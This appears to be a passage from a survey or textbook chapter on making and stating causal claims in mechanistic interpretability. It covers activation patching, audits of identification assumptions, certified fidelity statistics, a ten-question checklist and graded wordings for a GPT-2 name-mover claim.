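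A second kind of question concerns concepts. "Would the model have refused if it had been more honest?" has no definite answer until someone specifies which edit counts as making it more honest. A third kind concerns people. Rerunning a model can't show what a user would have done after getting different advice, so here we are in the same position as the medical researchers.

Claims of necessity can be ambiguous too. Joshi and colleagues treat "without this component, the output would have been different" as a counterfactual that requires us to specify what stays fixed. They are right, as GPT-2's backup heads showed. But researchers can remove a head with its backups either free to change or frozen, so they only need to report which experiment they mean.

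### The quantity, the interventions and the rival explanations

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify three things. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

For the four reviews, the estimand could be the average change in the probability of "positive", and the intervention class could be raising the feature by a fixed amount. Features A and B have the same average effect, so they would be in the same equivalence class. If the estimand is instead the change on each review, they are in different classes because their effects on the sarcastic review differ.

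Changing the set of interventions tested can matter just as much. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits by swapping some of its internal values between images. One simplified version agreed with the original network 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim that the simplified network is faithful is too vague to be right or wrong unless it specifies which swaps it covers.

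Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, describe a procedure for narrowing a list of candidate explanations to an equivalence class. They choose an intervention on which the candidates disagree, run it, and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result. They repeat this until the remaining candidates agree on the result of every intervention below a chosen cost. Those candidates may still differ in other ways, but if the true explanation was on the original list, their shared predictions for these interventions are correct.

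Researchers tested this procedure on networks that read images of three digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no mistakes on new ones. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the answers based on shape 26% of the time, as often as answers based on colour would. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to determine what each network was responding to.

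The guarantee holds only if the true explanation is on the original list. In another test, it wasn't, because the network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. The procedure could still finish normally and issue an invalid certificate. Running 20 random interventions afterwards exposed 69% of these failures. This seems a sensible precaution for any method that chooses among explanations proposed in advance.

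### Do published papers say what they assume?

Textbooks are not always this careful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that activation patching allows "definitive causal claims" but doesn't specify which ones.

Joshi and colleagues surveyed 186 claims from 50 papers to see whether the wording went beyond what the methods supported. In the first round, a language model under human supervision labelled 53.5% of the claims as open to a more causal reading than the method justified, for example because a paper called a patching result "the circuit". When seven language models repeated the labelling under standard conditions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The uncertainty is understandable, since the survey classes the word "encodes" as counterfactual in its codebook but as associational in its checklist.

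Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for something more specific. Identification means showing that the evidence, together with stated assumptions, leaves only one answer or one class of equivalent answers. For activation patching, they list three assumptions that a claim about a circuit may need:

- The chosen components include every route that matters.
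- The patch doesn't activate routes that are normally dormant.
- The output measure captures the behaviour in question.

They first audited ten papers, including the studies of GPT-2's name circuit, the price task in Alpaca and the patch through a silent unit. None had a section dedicated to identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five papers supported a causal claim with a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, without separately stating what would make the score identify a mechanism. Three did this partially, and the other two, both mainly about the failures of existing methods, treated validation and identification as separate questions.

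Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the results don't show how common these practices are. Some of the codes also look harsh. For example, Wang and colleagues' paper on the name circuit is coded as having no test that could have falsified its claims, but they searched for the removals on which their circuit and the model differed most, and reported that the circuit failed this test.

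In the second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section in any of them. But they read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely show whether the main text has such a section. The result therefore adds little to the first audit, although Lin and Liu consider it their most robust finding.

The coders judged that between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers offered validation in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders' agreement was modest, at 0.43 for this question and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu think the second figure strengthens their case because it suggests that papers don't state assumptions clearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear.

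We therefore can't use the two surveys to estimate how often researchers overclaim. But the surveys do show that a high score may not justify the conclusion people draw from it. Earlier examples showed this too, including the misleading patch in the three-unit network, which had a perfect score.

### A rule for disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from economics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to state what would have to be true for their data to reveal it. A paper on interpretability would have to do five things:

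1. State in the abstract whether it claims causation or only association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes without it, or describe a result that would count against it.
5. Discuss what would be left of the conclusion if the main assumptions failed.

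Lin and Liu consider three objections to their rule. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature, but the rule doesn't require any particular theory of causation, and researchers already rely on these assumptions whether they state them or not. The third is that researchers would paste the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu accept this risk and want reviewers to check that each disclosure is substantive.

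Another objection is that some causal claims need hardly any assumptions. If researchers report that patching a head raised the logit difference by 1.2 on 500 listed prompts, they measured exactly what they claim. But they need assumptions to call the head part of "the mechanism" or to extend the result to other prompts.

Economists rely on assumptions partly because they can't rerun an economy, but interpretability researchers can often test theirs. For example, they can check whether a patch works through a dormant route by holding that route at its ordinary value. The fourth requirement is therefore the most useful, and where a test is possible, it should come before an argument that the assumption is plausible.

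### What a statistical guarantee covers

Even a well-defined quantity can't be estimated reliably without enough data. Researchers often check their results as they go and stop when a score looks good, which makes lucky runs more likely to be published. With Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), the researcher specifies which inputs and interventions the claim covers, how often each occurs, and a score between 0 and 1. CIF then gives a range for the average score that remains valid however often the researcher checks the results.

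An ordinary 95% confidence interval based on a standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality) has a margin of

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

where n is the number of tests. For 2,000 tests this is 0.03. Allowing the researcher to check after every test and stop at any time widens the margin to 0.07. A more sophisticated version, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, reduced it to about 0.005 in Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2.

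Those experiments restored sets of heads from the name circuit. Restoring three name movers recovered 96.4% of the clean behaviour on average, and 110 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%. A set of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Both results are statistically secure, but we can't tell from them which set is "the" circuit. As the "Nobel Peace" example showed, restoring late components also restores the results of everything that fed into them.

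The score can also hide failures. CIF limits each recovery score to between 0 and 1, so a patch that makes the result on a prompt worse counts as having no effect. If four prompts score 1, 1, 1 and -1, the true average is 0.5, but the certified quantity is 0.75. Researchers who care about these failures also need to certify how often they occur.

When researchers search through many components, the best result may be due to chance. One simple correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of components, so a search through GPT-2 small's 144 heads would use an error rate of about 0.035% instead of 5% for each head.

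Asiaee acknowledges that CIF addresses estimation, not identification. It can establish that a score of 0.96 is accurate, but someone still has to show what that score means.

### A checklist

These proposals overlap a good deal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, adds that evidence for a circuit is strong when several kinds of test agree and when patching unrelated states doesn't have the same effect. Together with the point about individual effects, they suggest ten questions:

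1. What exactly did the researchers measure, and on which inputs?
2. Which interventions does the claim cover, and what stays fixed during them?
3. Is the claim about an association, an average effect or a particular case, and does the evidence match?
4. How much do the effects vary between inputs, and are any of them reversed?
5. Did the researchers both restore the component and remove it?
6. Which other explanations would have passed the same tests?
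7. What does the conclusion assume, and what result would count against each assumption?
8. Do unrelated components, or networks with random weights, pass too?
9. Does the result hold for new inputs, different wording and other ways of removing the component?
10. How uncertain is the result, allowing for when the researchers stopped and how many components they tried?

A paper doesn't need a good answer to all ten questions. An exploratory study might answer only the first three and limit its claim accordingly. The sixth question is the easiest to neglect, because a researcher has to think of an alternative before testing it.

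### One claim at several strengths

The claim "this head causes the model to copy the name", made about a name mover in GPT-2 small, doesn't specify what would happen if someone removed the head, or whether "copy" covers untested names. The table shows how to word the claim for different kinds of evidence. The figures 2.58 and 0.29 are Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results for one name mover, and the other results are invented.

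| Evidence | What a researcher could write |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns on ordinary runs | On 95% of the test sentences, this head attends most to the name that the model writes next. |
| Restoring the head in corrupted runs | On sentences of this pattern, restoring the head raises the logit difference by 2.58 on average. |
| Corrupting the head in clean runs | Corrupting this head alone lowers the logit difference by 0.29 on average, with later heads free to respond. |
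| Rerunning one sentence | In this sentence, the model would still have preferred "Mary" if this head had been removed. |
| Removing the head with its backups frozen | When the backup heads can't respond, removing this head lowers the logit difference on 90% of the test sentences. |
| Patching in the head's output from sentences with new names | The head raises the logit of whichever name it attended to, including names that the researchers hadn't used before. |

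The result for a single sentence is counterfactual, which puts it at Pearl's highest level, but it tells us less about the head's general role than the averages do. These claims therefore don't simply get stronger from top to bottom. The last row comes closest to justifying the word "copy", because it predicts which name will benefit in untested cases.

None of this evidence supports the original sentence if readers take it to mean that the model needs this head. A researcher with all six results could write: "This head is one of several that raise the logit of the name they attend to. Restoring it strongly increases the model's preference for the right name, but removing only this head has little effect on average, partly because other heads compensate."
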